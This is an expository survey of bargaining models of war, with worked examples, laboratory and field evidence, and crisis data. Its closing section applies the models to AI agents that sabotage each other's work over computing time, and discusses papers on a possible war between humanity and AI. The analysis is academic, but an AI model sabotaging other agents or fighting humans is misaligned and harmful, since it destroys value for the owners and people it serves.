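Fey and Kenkel also study alternating offers when neither side benefits from the prize until they settle, so each round of talks wastes part of its value. A type that is going to fight does so immediately. Only types that intend to settle would continue, and since they all value a settlement equally, they would all agree to the same terms in the next round. The proposer does better by offering slightly more attractive terms now and avoiding the delay. The bargaining therefore ends in the first round, with either a settlement or a war.

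The right to make a counteroffer can still affect the first offer. If talks continued, the responder would make the next offer and could get 1/(1 + δ) of the prize. Because of the delay, that share is worth only δ/(1 + δ) to the responder now. The proposer gains nothing by offering less than this, since a responder that didn't want to fight would wait and make a counteroffer.

In the example with a range of costs, counteroffers make no difference when δ is 0.5. The proposer demands 0.65, as in an ultimatum, and runs a 37.5 percent risk of war. When δ is 0.9, it can demand only about 0.53, and the risk falls to about 7 percent. So patience can reduce the risk of war in Fey and Kenkel's model as well.

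The risk disappears only if the responder can get more by bargaining than the proposer would have offered anyway. If the proposer's chance of winning is 0.3 instead of 0.5, its best ultimatum gives the responder 0.55 of the prize. Even a very patient responder could expect no more than half the prize from continued bargaining, so it gains nothing from the right to make a counteroffer, and the risk of war stays at 37.5 percent.

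Leventoğlu and Tarar assume instead that the two sides keep receiving their existing shares while they talk, so waiting moves benefits from one side to the other without destroying any. This is why some of their equilibria have delayed settlements, which can't happen in Fey and Kenkel's games where delay destroys benefits. Which assumption is better depends on the dispute. Two states arguing over a province that one of them already governs lose little of its value by talking, whereas two firms that can't use a patent until they settle lose some of its value every month.

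The peaceful equilibria also fit Fey and Kenkel's claim that every type that settles gets the same terms. When δ is 0.9, the proposer in the two-type example offers 0.54 and everyone accepts, as they would if it had issued an ultimatum demanding 0.46. That ultimatum is safe, but much more generous than the one the proposer would have chosen. Counteroffers can stop the proposer from choosing its favourite ultimatum. Whether they remove the risk of war therefore depends on who controls the bargaining, how patient the responder is and what each side expects the other to do.

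### Bargaining that the equivalence doesn't cover

The results change when the side that controls the bargaining also has the private information. Suppose the proposer's chance of winning is either 0.7 (strong) or 0.4 (weak), only the proposer knows which, and war costs each side 0.1. Leventoğlu shows that if the proposer is at least 60 percent likely to be strong, both types do best to make the same moderate demand, which the responder accepts. If the proposer is less likely to be strong, a strong proposer demands 0.8 and a weak one demands 0.5. The responder accepts the lower demand but refuses the higher one 60 percent of the time, just often enough to stop a weak proposer from bluffing. War then happens because a strong proposer risks it to prove its strength, not because it is gambling on the responder's type.

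Fey and Kenkel also exclude bargaining tactics that change the value of war. A state can improve its chances in a war by prolonging talks while it prepares a surprise attack, or by mobilising its army. The negotiation then can't be compared with a single ultimatum, because the value of refusing the ultimatum depends on what each side did beforehand. Their result on delay also doesn't apply when the two sides learn new information during the bargaining, as they do when they exchange offers between battles.

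## How do offers separate strong from weak opponents once fighting has begun?

Most wars consist of many battles, and the two sides can exchange offers between them. This section therefore drops the earlier assumption that war is a single event that ends the bargaining. A responder that refuses an offer now has to fight only until the next one. If battles hurt soft responders more than tough ones, a soft responder has more reason to accept early. The proposer can then learn from a refusal that the responder is more likely to be tough, without fighting the whole war.

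### Two offers and one battle

Suppose a full war consists of five battles, the odds of winning are even, and no battle changes them. Each battle costs the proposer 0.05, a soft responder 0.10 and a tough responder 0.04. Before the fighting starts, war is worth 0.30 to a tough responder (0.50 minus the cost of five battles) and 0 to a soft one. The proposer can make a new offer before each battle.

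The proposer can safely offer the responder 0.30 at once, which both types accept, or start lower and raise the offer after one battle. By then a tough responder faces losses from only four more battles, so it expects 0.34 from the rest of the war, and the proposer has to offer that much. A soft responder could hold out for 0.34 too, but it would lose 0.10 in the battle, so it will accept 0.24 at the start. Before a war, soft responders lose little by waiting for a better offer, but once fighting has begun they have to fight a battle to get one.

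Compared with the safe offer, starting low saves the proposer 0.06 if the responder is soft. If the responder is tough, the proposer loses 0.05 in the battle and then concedes an extra 0.04, for a total loss of 0.09. The earlier rule for two types still applies, but to one battle instead of a whole war. D is now the difference between the two types' battle costs, and L is the sum of the proposer's and the tough type's battle costs. Starting low is better when 0.06q is greater than 0.09(1 - q), which means that q, the chance of a soft responder, must be above 60 percent.

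The first offer is 0.10 lower than the second, but the proposer gains only 0.06 because it could have satisfied the tough type with 0.30 before the battle.

If the proposer could commit itself to fighting all five battles after a refusal, it could issue an ordinary ultimatum. Every cost would be five times as large, so the threshold would still be 60 percent. When the responder is 80 percent likely to be soft, the three choices compare as follows:

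| | Safe offer | Low offer, then a better one after a battle | Ultimatum backed by the whole war |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offer to the responder | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0 |
| Proposer's payoff if the responder is soft | 0.70 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| Proposer's payoff if the responder is tough | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| Proposer's average payoff | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Average amount destroyed | 0 | 0.018 | 0.09 |

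Fighting breaks out 20 percent of the time under both risky choices, but the ultimatum destroys five times as much. The proposer would still prefer the ultimatum. But after one battle with a tough responder, the proposer would rather concede 0.34 than fight four more. Soft responders know this, so they won't accept an offer of nothing at the start.

### Learning from refusals and from battles

In this example, the proposer learns about its opponent's type only from the refusal, not from the result of the battle, because the two types fight equally well and differ only in how much they suffer.

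When an opponent's strength is hidden, fighting gives information about it even if nobody makes an offer. Suppose a government thinks a rebel group is 75 percent likely to be weak. A weak group has a 37 percent chance of surviving each year of fighting, and a strong one can't be defeated. If the group is still fighting after a year, the chance that it is weak falls to about 52 percent, and after two years to about 29 percent.

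In the early 2000s several political scientists modelled bargaining between battles. In Darren Filson and Suzanne Werner's 2002 model, battles use up each side's limited resources, and a side that runs too low is defeated. The attacker doesn't know how likely the defender is to win a battle, as Slantchev (2002) explains in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium in a Stochastic Bargaining Model*. The attacker makes all the offers and uses them to separate weaker defenders from stronger ones. Filson and Werner solved a case with only two periods, and in *The Dynamics of Bargaining and War* (2007) they describe the settings they had studied as simple.

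In Powell's *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting* (2004), the side without private information also makes all the offers, but it can make many of them between battles. According to the summary of his results in Fearon and Jin's *Armed Conflict Bargaining* (2021), when the proposer doesn't know the opponent's cost of fighting, no battles occur if it can make enough offers before the first one. When it doesn't know the opponent's strength, the two sides may have to fight at least once, and the proposer learns from both the refusals and the battles.

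In the model in *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003), both sides can make offers. They fight over a series of military objectives, one per battle, until they settle or one side has taken them all. The responder knows its chance of winning each battle, but the proposer doesn't. A weak responder can refuse an offer to look strong, but it can't choose to win a battle, so battle results are harder to fake than refusals.

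Battle outcomes are also noisy. If a strong responder wins 60 percent of battles and a weak one 40 percent, a single victory raises the chance that the responder is strong only from 50 to 60 percent. A responder that refuses an offer every weak responder would have accepted immediately shows that it is strong. Slantchev concludes that offers and refusals reveal more than battles do, and that the sides use both to reach a settlement before either wins outright. On this view, a war can end without either side expecting defeat, once they agree closely enough on how likely each outcome is. A weak state may gain by fighting a short war it can't win if its opponent slightly overestimates its strength.

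Slantchev (2006) acknowledged in a correction that the original proof had overlooked what a proposer can learn from receiving an acceptable offer. If only a weaker responder would make such an offer, the proposer should infer that it faces a weaker responder. The revised condition for making a risky offer has the same form as the rule above, except that D now depends on how much more likely the weaker responder is than the stronger one to lose the next battle. If it is 30 percentage points more likely to lose, and losing instead of winning would reduce the later settlement by 0.2, D is 0.06.

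The correction also shows why a patient responder may make demands it knows the proposer will refuse. A reasonable offer would reveal weakness, so the responder does better to fight another battle and wait for the proposer's offer.

### Why wouldn't such a war end quickly?

A soft responder accepts a low offer because it would have to fight a battle to get a better one. The more often the proposer can revise its offer, the less the responder has to fight between offers. If the proposer in the five-battle example could make ten offers per battle, a soft responder would lose 0.01 instead of 0.10 by waiting for the next offer. If the responder is 80 percent likely to be soft, the proposer would then gain only 0.003 on average by starting low, and a war with a tough responder would last a tenth of a battle.

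Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who made the same argument about a seller that can keep cutting its price.

*Fighting rather than Bargaining* (Fearon 2007) applies the argument to war. Fearon argues that if the two sides could bind themselves to any deal they accepted, the fighting needed to separate weak opponents from strong ones would shrink towards nothing as offers came faster. Private information alone would then be a much better explanation of why a war starts than of why it goes on for years.

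An example in Fearon and Jin shows how strong this effect is when only costs are hidden. A government makes offers to a rebel group that is 75 percent likely to be soft. If the two sides never settled, the war would last a year on average. With monthly offers it lasts at most three months, and with daily offers at most three days. Since 1945, the median war between states has lasted 3.4 months, but the median civil war has lasted eight years and the longest more than 60.

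### When accepting an offer is dangerous

Fearon argues that wars last a long time because deals often aren't binding. A rebel group that accepts a modest offer reveals that it is weak, and the government can then go back on the deal and offer less. Economists call this a ratchet effect.

The government could try to make up for this with an opening offer that is generous to a weak group. But if a group loses little by fighting on until the next offer, the opening offer has to be so large that a strong group would also take it and then return to war. No offer can then separate the two types, though fighting still can, because weak groups are more likely to collapse.

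In Fearon's model, a government that is confident enough that the group it faces is weak makes offers that it knows both weak and strong groups will refuse. If the group survives for long enough, the government decides that the group is probably strong and makes an offer that both types accept. This deal lasts because accepting it doesn't reveal weakness.

The delay can be long. Suppose a weak group would survive for a year on average, the government discounts the future at 5 percent a year, and fighting wastes a fifth of the prize's benefits while it lasts. If a strong group insists on half the prize and the government starts out 75 percent sure that the group is weak, Fearon's formula gives a war that lasts up to five years and about two on average. More frequent offers wouldn't shorten the war, because the government learns only from the group's survival.

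This result assumes that the government has most of the bargaining power once it knows it faces a weak group. If a weak group could still expect good terms after revealing its weakness, it would be more willing to accept an offer, and offers could again separate weak groups from strong ones.

### Long wars with binding deals

The claim that binding deals would end wars quickly holds when only the responder's costs are hidden, but not always when its strength is hidden. Fearon himself revised the argument in his paper with Jin, and Baliga and Sjöström (2023) challenged it directly in *Long Wars*.

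Hidden strength matters because the proposer can make a deal that turns out worse for it than fighting. Suppose a government expects to get 0.8 of the prize by fighting a weak group, and a strong group won't settle for less than 0.4. Conceding 0.4 leaves the government with 0.6, which is less than it expects from fighting a weak group, so it has a reason to fight on until it is more convinced that the group is strong. When only the costs of fighting are hidden, any deal that satisfies a group with low costs is also better for the government than fighting a group with high costs, so the government wants to settle quickly.

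In one of Fearon and Jin's examples, a weak group would survive for three years on average and a strong one can't be defeated. The government again starts out 75 percent sure that the group is weak, and fighting wastes a tenth of the prize's benefits. With monthly offers, the war can last up to 8.7 years and averages 3.4. Weekly offers reduce these figures only to 8.5 and 3.0 years. Fearon and Jin warn that the model is too simple to fit to real wars, but the example shows that rapid offers don't necessarily end a war quickly.

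Baliga and Sjöström reach a similar conclusion without working out exactly how the two sides bargain. They start from what each side can guarantee itself by fighting to the end. Suppose a weak group collapses at a rate of 1 a year, while a strong group and the government each collapse at a rate of 0.1. Each side gets 0.3 of the prize's benefits during the war, the discount rate is 5 percent, and the group is 75 percent likely to be weak. A strong group can then expect the equivalent of 0.46 of the prize from fighting, and the government 0.78.

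Together these come to more than the whole prize, because the government's figure reflects its hope that the group is weak. The government won't concede 0.46 straight away, and it can't plan to do so soon afterwards, because a weak group would pretend to be strong and wait. By Baliga and Sjöström's formula, there is at least a 50 percent chance that a war with a strong group lasts a year, however quickly the government can make offers. In one equilibrium they describe, the government offers nothing for about 2.8 years unless one side collapses first. The published version of the paper (Baliga and Sjöström 2026) also derives a minimum for the expected length of the war.

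Outside help can make such a war longer. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of air defence weapons that only a strong group knows how to use. The weapons raise the share a strong group insists on, so a weak group has more to gain by imitating it. The government therefore needs more evidence that the group is strong before it will concede that much.

### Which explanation fits actual wars?

When deals are binding, Fearon and Jin's model predicts that the government will keep improving its offer. They observe that combatants more often hold to demands the other side won't accept, sometimes for years, and then start serious negotiations quite suddenly. This pattern looks more like the version of the model in which accepting an offer is dangerous. They cite Dan Reiter's study of 22 decisions about ending six major wars between states, which found that leaders often kept or even increased their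 demands after serious defeats, partly because they feared that a concession would look weak.

The pattern also counts against two rival explanations. If both sides had been too optimistic, each should have lowered its demands step by step as battles went against it. If one side fought because it feared its opponent would grow stronger and break any deal, the war should have continued until one side won, yet many wars end in settlements. Fearon and Jin accept that all three causes can operate in the same war. The remedies differ, however, because better military analysis from a third party might correct misplaced optimism, while a side afraid to reveal weakness needs someone to guarantee the deal.

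## Do people bargain this way when the other side's limits are hidden?

The risk-return tradeoff predicts offers as well as wars. A proposer should ask for more when it thinks the responder is probably soft, and for less when its own costs of war are higher. Testing this requires knowing what the responder would have accepted and what the proposer believed, and governments rarely reveal either. In a laboratory, experimenters can assign the costs of war themselves and pay participants to state their beliefs accurately.

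Even in an experiment, a refusal doesn't prove that hidden information caused it. Responders in ultimatum experiments often turn down a small share because they resent it, even though nothing is hidden and refusing leaves them with less. A proposer that expects this should be more cautious. In the two-type example with unknown resolve, the proposer demands 0.9 if it thinks a soft responder is more than 40 percent likely. If a quarter of soft responders would refuse that demand out of resentment, the threshold rises to about 53 percent. A proposer that thought the two types equally likely would then be right to make the safer demand, but an observer who overlooked the resentment would think it should have taken the risk. So an experiment needs a comparison group in which nothing is hidden.

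### Hidden costs of war in the laboratory

Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, compared bargaining with and without knowledge of the other side's cost of war. Participants played the leaders of two countries, A and B, dividing a prize of 10 points. They were paid 50 cents a point in 9 of the 17 rounds. Country A made a demand, and B either agreed or went to war. War gave each side 5 points minus its cost. In one group, both players knew that war cost each side 2 points. In the other, players knew only their own cost and that the computer would pick each cost from the whole numbers 0 to 4.

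The game also had a second stage, in which A became stronger. In some rounds A's first demand was binding, and in others A could change it after becoming stronger. Quek found that conflict was much more common when A could change its demand. Hiding the costs made no significant difference.

This looks like evidence against the tradeoff, but the instructions published with *Rationalist Experiments on War* show that everyone's cost was in fact 2. That changes what the theory predicts. When A's demand is binding and A doesn't know B's cost, its options are:

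| A's demand | Chance of war, as A sees it | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 5.0 |
| 6 | 20% | 5.4 |
| 7 | 40% | 5.4 |
| 8 | 60% | 5.0 |
| 9 | 80% | 4.2 |

A should demand 6 or 7 and accept some risk. But a responder with a cost of 2 expects 3 points from war, so it should accept either demand. Only responders with costs of 0 or 1 would have fought over a demand of 7, and there were none. A proposer could therefore take exactly the risk the theory recommends and never be refused.

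If A can change its demand, the theory predicts war whether or not costs are hidden, because B expects worse terms later. So for the players who took part, hidden costs should have made no difference under either rule. The tradeoff predicts Quek's result, but we would see the same result if proposers ignored risk and always asked for 6. A better test would be to give some responders low costs and see whether they fight.

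Another experiment comes closer to testing whether beliefs matter. In *An Experimental Analysis of Strikes in Bargaining Games with One-Sided Private Information* (1991), Robert Forsythe, John Kennan and Barry Sopher had pairs of players bargain over a sum of money whose size only one player in each pair knew. If they failed to agree, neither got anything, an outcome the experimenters called a strike.

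Suppose the sum is either $10 or $4. An uninformed player who could issue an ultimatum would choose between demanding $4, which the other player can always pay, and demanding $10, which succeeds only if the sum is large. By the earlier rule, with L equal to $4 and D equal to $6, demanding $10 is better when the large sum is more than 40 percent likely. Forsythe, Kennan and Sopher let their players bargain freely, but theory predicts strikes under the same condition, and strikes were more common in the games that met it. This link between the condition and disagreement is better evidence for the tradeoff than Quek's result, but it doesn't show that players who held out for more had weighed the odds.

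### What people learn from an opponent's choices

A proposer also has to interpret refusals correctly. *Belief Updating in Sequential Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Tingley and Wang, 2010) measured how well people do this in 12 sessions, in which 96 students played about 3,000 games.

In the game, a challenger decided whether to challenge a defender, who could resist or concede. If the defender resisted, the challenger could fight or back down. Neither player could make offers. If the defender conceded, the challenger gained 0.5 and the defender lost 0.3. If they fought, each player received 0.5 plus a value hidden from the opponent, which could be positive or negative and averaged zero. After each move, players guessed their opponent's hidden value and earned more for closer guesses.

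Tingley and Wang varied what backing down cost the challenger. If it costs only 0.1, everyone should challenge, because a failed bluff does little harm. If it costs 0.3, only players who are prepared to fight should challenge. Tingley and Wang give the actual choices in their *Supplementary Material* (2010):

| | Cost of 0.1: theory | Cost of 0.1: actual | Cost of 0.3: theory | Cost of 0.3: actual |
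|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challengers who challenge | 100% | 78% | 67% | 71% |
| Defenders who resist a challenge | 77% | 74% | 69% | 70% |
| Challengers who fight if the defender resists | 65% | 83% | 100% | 91% |
| All games that end in a fight | 50% | 48% | 46% | 45% |

The last row follows from the other three. Fights were almost exactly as common as the theory predicts, but partly because two errors cancelled out. When players lost little by backing down, too few of them bluffed, and those who did challenge were too ready to fight.

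Players adjusted their guesses about their opponents in the right direction, but usually not far enough. When a defender resisted, challengers guessed an average private value of 0.55 if the penalty for backing down was small and 0.64 if it was large. The true averages were 0.72 and 0.86, so challengers made about three quarters of the right adjustment. They did worse when a defender conceded, guessing -1.19 and -1.36 when the true averages were -1.93 and -1.88. About a third of them still guessed zero, as if they had learned nothing from the concession. Defenders were the exception, as they slightly overestimated the players who challenged them.

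An error of this size would make a proposer somewhat reckless. In the earlier example with unknown strength, the threshold for the risky demand was 40 percent for a proposer that learned fully from a refusal and 28 percent for one that learned nothing. A proposer that made three quarters of the right adjustment would have a threshold of about 37 percent, fairly close to the correct 40.

Even this may overstate the problem. In Tingley and Wang's game, a challenger who meets resistance doesn't need to know the defender's private value, because it doesn't affect the challenger's payoff. Defenders could use their beliefs about the challenger, and they correctly inferred that a challenge meant more when backing down was expensive. Tingley and Wang suggest that people may learn more from an opponent's choice when what they learn matters to their own decision, but they leave the question open.

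Fearon found no leaders who took an opponent's stubbornness as a sign that their own side was less likely to win. The students did draw a similar inference, though incompletely, which makes an inability to reason this way a slightly weaker explanation for Fearon's finding. But the students had to infer an opponent's taste for fighting, which is closer to resolve than to strength.

The experiment also provides little evidence about why bargaining fails. A fight was worth 0.5 on average to each player, so fighting usually gave the two players more in total than any other outcome. In the models of war, by contrast, fighting always destroys something that the two sides could have shared.

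### Bluffing, and decisions made by groups

Kim, Palfrey and Zeidel (2025), in *Team Equilibrium in Crisis Bargaining Games*, found larger departures from the theory. In their game, the first player is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only that player knows which. The first player gives in or fights. If the first player fights, the second can back down or fight back, and fighting back wins only if the first player is weak.

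A strong first player should always fight, and a weak one should bluff just often enough to leave the second player indifferent between fighting and backing down. Suppose the second player loses 1 point by backing down and wins or loses 3 by fighting. The second player is then indifferent if there is a two-thirds chance that the opponent is strong, which happens when weak players bluff half the time. If the second player would win or lose 9 points by fighting instead, weak players should bluff 80 percent of the time, even though their own payoffs haven't changed.

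People don't seem to bargain this way. Kim and colleagues tested four sets of payoffs, and the standard equilibrium predicted behaviour worse than assuming that weak first players and all second players toss a coin. A model in which each person's preferences vary slightly at random did much better. In 88 percent of cases, it correctly predicted whether people would fight more or less often than in the standard equilibrium.

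The failure matters less for the tradeoff than it may seem, because the proposer of an ultimatum only has to compare the likely gain from a higher demand with the likely loss. It doesn't need to act at random to keep anyone indifferent. But small random influences on its choice could change the risk of war a great deal. In Quek's game, the average payoffs from demands of 5 to 8 differ by at most 0.4 points, or 20 cents, while the chance of war ranges from zero to 60 percent.

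Kim and colleagues also had teams of five play the game by voting. Some teams fought if a majority voted to, and others fought unless all five members voted against it. If each member has a 30 percent chance of voting to fight, the first kind of team fights about 16 percent of the time and the second about 83 percent. In the experiment, the difference between the two rules was also significant. Teams were better than individuals at choosing the best reply to how their opponents actually played, but the results were no closer to the standard equilibrium. The difference between the voting rules is a problem for any model that treats a government as one person, because how much risk a government runs may depend on who has to agree.

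### Used cars and plea bargains

Outside the laboratory, the stakes are real and the bargainers have experience, but researchers can't see their limits either. Bradley Larsen studied wholesale used-car auctions in *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021). When the highest bid falls short of the seller's secret reserve price, the highest bidder and the seller can haggle. Larsen used the bids, reserve prices and offers to estimate how much each side valued the car, and concluded that some negotiations fail even though the buyer values the car more than the seller does.

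Experienced traders do lose deals that would have benefited both of them, but a lost deal doesn't show whether someone deliberately risked it. A seller who holds out for another $200 may have judged that the buyer would probably pay, misread the market, or just been stubborn. Both sides also have hidden limits here. A seller who fails to agree can still sell the car to someone else, so a failed negotiation does much less harm than most wars.

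Plea bargaining looks more like the ultimatum, since a prosecutor offers a sentence and the defendant accepts it or goes to trial. The defendant may know better than the prosecutor how likely a conviction is. In *Bargaining with Asymmetric Information* (2017), Bernardo Silveira applied a version of Bebchuk's settlement model to criminal cases in North Carolina.

Court records include the sentences that defendants accepted but not the offers they refused. Silveira fills this gap by assuming that prosecutors make the best offer they can, given what they know, which lets him estimate how changes in sentencing law would affect plea bargains. His estimates can't be used to test whether prosecutors weigh the risk of a trial in this way, because he assumes that they do.

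### Ultimatums in 406 crises

Fey and Kenkel ran a rough test of whether the form of bargaining matters in disputes between states. They looked at 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007, leaving out those between states already at war with each other. They counted a crisis as involving an ultimatum if someone made a specific demand, threatened force and set a deadline.

War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13 percent) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14 percent). Some earlier scholars had expected ultimatums to be especially dangerous. Paul Gordon Lauren, for example, argued in 1972 that they raise tensions and leave less room to bargain.

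Fey and Kenkel then controlled for other differences between the crises, such as whether a major power took part, how far apart the states were and whether one side was much stronger. Six crises lacked the necessary data, which left 400. The estimated effect of an ultimatum on war was negative but not statistically significant (coefficient -0.62, standard error 0.45, p = 0.17).

This fits their theory. They predicted no difference because a proposer's best ultimatum carries the same risk of war as any other procedure that serves the proposer equally well.

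The comparison is a weak test, though, and Fey and Kenkel say they can't rule out a meaningful effect. For a crisis with a 14 percent chance of war without an ultimatum, their 95 percent confidence interval for the chance of war with one runs from about 3.5 to 17.5 percent. The data therefore count against a large increase in risk, but an ultimatum could still make war much less likely or slightly more likely.

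States also choose when to issue ultimatums. Suppose an ultimatum doubles the risk of war with any given opponent, but states use them mostly against opponents that are half as likely to fight. War would then be equally common with and without ultimatums, even though each ultimatum raised the risk. Fey and Kenkel's prediction is about the procedures that states choose, and they don't claim that making a state switch to an ultimatum would leave the risk unchanged.

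The same difficulty limits what we can learn from the data about counteroffers. If longer talks usually prevented war, we might expect fewer wars in the crises without ultimatums, but there is no sign of that. However, states may hold longer talks when a dispute is harder to settle.

Fey and Kenkel also predicted that the terms of settlement would be the same with and without an ultimatum. They had no direct measure of the terms, so they used a five-point index of participants' satisfaction with the outcome. They again found no significant difference (p = 0.24). Satisfaction is a poor substitute for the terms, because a government that expected to lose everything may be pleased with a small share.

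The tradeoff's central claim is about how much a proposer demands, given what it believes. The crisis data include neither the size of the demands nor the beliefs behind them. They also leave out disputes that a generous offer settled before they became crises, so they can't show how often proposers make safe offers.

### Why individual wars are hard to predict

Better records would help with some of these problems, but Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that one of them is built into the theory. War happens when a proposer offers less than the responder would accept. If there had been a visible sign that the offer was too low, a rational proposer would have offered more. So the proposer couldn't see whatever separates the crises that end in war from those that don't, and neither could an outside observer who knows no more than the proposer.

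Gartzke compares the proposer to an archer who has allowed for the wind but can't anticipate the small influences that also affect where each arrow lands. On this view, explaining why a particular crisis led to war is like "accounting for the advent of 'heads' in the toss of a coin".

The comparison with a coin goes too far. Gartzke uses Fearon's $100 example, in which war costs the proposer $20 and the responder a hidden amount of up to $50. He says the proposer's best demand is one that the average responder would just accept, which makes war and peace equally likely. But if every cost from $0 to $50 is equally likely, the best demand is $65. Only responders with costs below $15 refuse it, so the chance of war is 30 percent. It would be 50 percent only if war cost the proposer nothing.

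Gartzke also says that the terms of a bargain already reflect everything both sides can observe, so visible conditions can't explain why some crises end in war. This is true of facts that change the terms of a deal without changing the risk, such as the odds of winning in the simplest model, but not of the proposer's own cost of war. In the earlier example with a range of costs, raising that cost from 0.1 to 0.3 cut the chance of war under the best demand from 37.5 to 12.5 percent. Among a thousand disputes of each kind, we would expect about 375 wars at the lower cost and 125 at the higher one, a difference an observer could easily detect.

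The observer can't say which disputes those will be. In the $100 example, someone who always predicts peace will be right 70 percent of the time, and nobody who lacks the responder's private information can do better, however much they know about the two countries. A historian may later be able to explain the refusal from the responder's archives, but the proposer couldn't see those archives when it made the offer.

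The tradeoff is hard to refute with case studies, because any single war or peaceful settlement is consistent with it. Gartzke thinks studying signalling is more promising. If hidden information causes wars, states that can credibly show their resolve should fight less often than similar states that can't, and researchers can test that by comparing many disputes.

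## Which assumptions of the result hold for AI negotiators?

Suppose two AI agents working for different companies have to divide 1,000 units of computing time. If they can't agree, each tries to take all of it by sabotaging the other's work, and each loses 100 units by doing so. The proposer would win 70 percent of the time against a weak responder and 40 percent of the time against a strong one, and it doesn't know which it faces.

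This is the earlier example of unknown strength with a different prize. A strong responder expects 500 units from a conflict and a weak one expects 200. The proposer can safely demand 500, or it can demand 800 and risk a conflict with a strong responder, from which it expects only 300. By the two-type rule, it should demand 800 if it thinks the responder is more than 40 percent likely to be weak.

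Under an ultimatum, the calculation assumes only a responder with a hidden reservation value and a proposer that maximises its average payoff, so it doesn't depend on human psychology. Human resentment of low offers can make gambling on one less attractive. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) suggests that game theory may describe advanced computer agents better than it describes people, including the ways in which rational agents fail to cooperate. Experiments are needed to show whether today's systems bargain like this. Much of the writing on the subject is conjecture, because most of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

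Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, list private information among the causes of conflict between AI agents. They point out that giving each agent its owner's goals doesn't prevent conflict if the owners want different things. They expect agents that share a goal to coordinate better as they become more capable, but warn that conflict between agents with different goals could get worse. The report builds on earlier work, including Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda on cooperation and conflict involving advanced AI, which they describe as more a set of research directions than an account of the risks.

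### When conflict costs less

Conflict between AI agents may destroy little, because nobody has to die and an owner can restore sabotaged software from a backup. Suppose a conflict destroys 25 units for each agent instead of 100, or 50 in total instead of 200. The gap between the two types' limits is still 300 units, because it comes from their different chances of winning. The threshold for the risky demand therefore falls from 40 percent to 50/(50 + 300), or about 14 percent.

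A proposer that thinks a weak responder is 20 percent likely would have made the safe offer when conflict was more destructive. Now it makes the risky demand and fights 80 percent of the time, which raises the average loss from zero to 40 units. If it thinks the two types are equally likely, it makes the risky demand in both cases, and the average loss falls from 100 units to 25. In this example, making conflict less destructive never makes fights rarer, but the average loss can rise or fall.

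The threshold wouldn't change if the agents differed only in their costs and all those costs fell by three quarters, because the gap between types would shrink in the same proportion as the loss from conflict. So low conflict costs are mainly a problem when agents are unsure of each other's strength.

It can also rule out a guaranteed peace. If the two types are equally likely, the proposer has a 55 percent chance of winning overall, and a strong responder has a 60 percent chance. By Fey and Ramsay's rule, a bargaining procedure that always avoids conflict exists only if the combined costs are at least 15 percent of the prize, or 150 units. Costs of 200 units meet that condition, but with costs of 50, any procedure that lets either agent fight carries some risk of conflict unless a strong responder can prove its strength.

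### How well can anyone judge an AI's strength?

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein (2025) considers a possible war between humanity and AI systems of roughly human-level power, and argues that the systems' strength will be unusually hard to judge. Test scores don't show how likely a system is to win, there are no earlier wars of this kind to learn from, and engineers have little insight into how a trained system will pursue its goals.

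But Goldstein describes a different mechanism from the risk-return tradeoff, in which the two sides disagree so much about the odds that no division satisfies both. This too happens more easily when conflict destroys less. In the computing example, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning have to add up to more than 120 percent when conflict destroys 200 units, but only to more than 105 percent when it destroys 50.

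Fearon argued that rational opponents with the same information shouldn't disagree about the odds. Goldstein replies that humans and AI systems may analyse the same data in very different ways, and that people who can't imagine an AI as a real opponent will be overconfident. This argument is stronger for humans facing AI than for two AI agents facing each other. Hammond and colleagues note that systems built from the same model may find it easier to reason about one another. Such agents might interpret shared evidence the same way but still have private information, which is enough to create the tradeoff.

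One of Goldstein's remedies is to measure AI capabilities better. Accurate measurements would remove the reason to gamble, but a small improvement could be just enough to make a cautious proposer switch to the risky demand.

A more hopeful post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *what would power seeking misaligned agi actually do*, argues, partly from examples in nature, that powerful agents with clashing goals usually end up cooperating, avoiding or ignoring each other, and that humans and advanced AI should be no different. But a largely peaceful record is consistent with the tradeoff, since proposers make safe offers whenever the odds are poor or they would lose a lot in a conflict. We can't infer from it what agents would do if conflict meant much smaller losses.

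### What a strong agent gains from proof

Fearon's result on cheap talk assumes that nobody can check a responder's claims. This may not hold for software, because one agent could read another's code or test a copy of it. The series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* (Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni, 2022) examines when research could prevent conflict between systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities. In one part, *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton treats the ability to disclose private information as a reason for optimism.

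The usual argument that agents will disclose their strength is known as unraveling. If others assume that a silent agent is weak, the strongest agents will prove their strength. The next strongest then have a reason to do the same, and so on until only the weakest are silent.

This argument fails at its first step under an ultimatum, because a strong responder expects 500 units whether or not it proves its strength. If the proof is free, strong responders might provide it and avoid the conflict, but they have no incentive to.

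An earlier version of DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022) claims that a strong country able to prove its strength would prefer to do so if this revealed nothing else. But the country's payoff in that version's example is the same whether or not it proves its strength.

The ability to disclose can hurt responders as a group. Suppose the proposer thinks a weak responder is 30 percent likely. Without disclosure, it makes the safe offer, and both types get 500 units. If responders can prove their strength and the proposer treats silence as weakness, strong responders still get 500, but weak ones get only 200 and the proposer keeps the other 300. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies a general version of this problem, in which a party that learns the other's type leaves that party only just enough to take part. It finds that in some equilibria,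 the party with private information is worse off than if it had no evidence to show.

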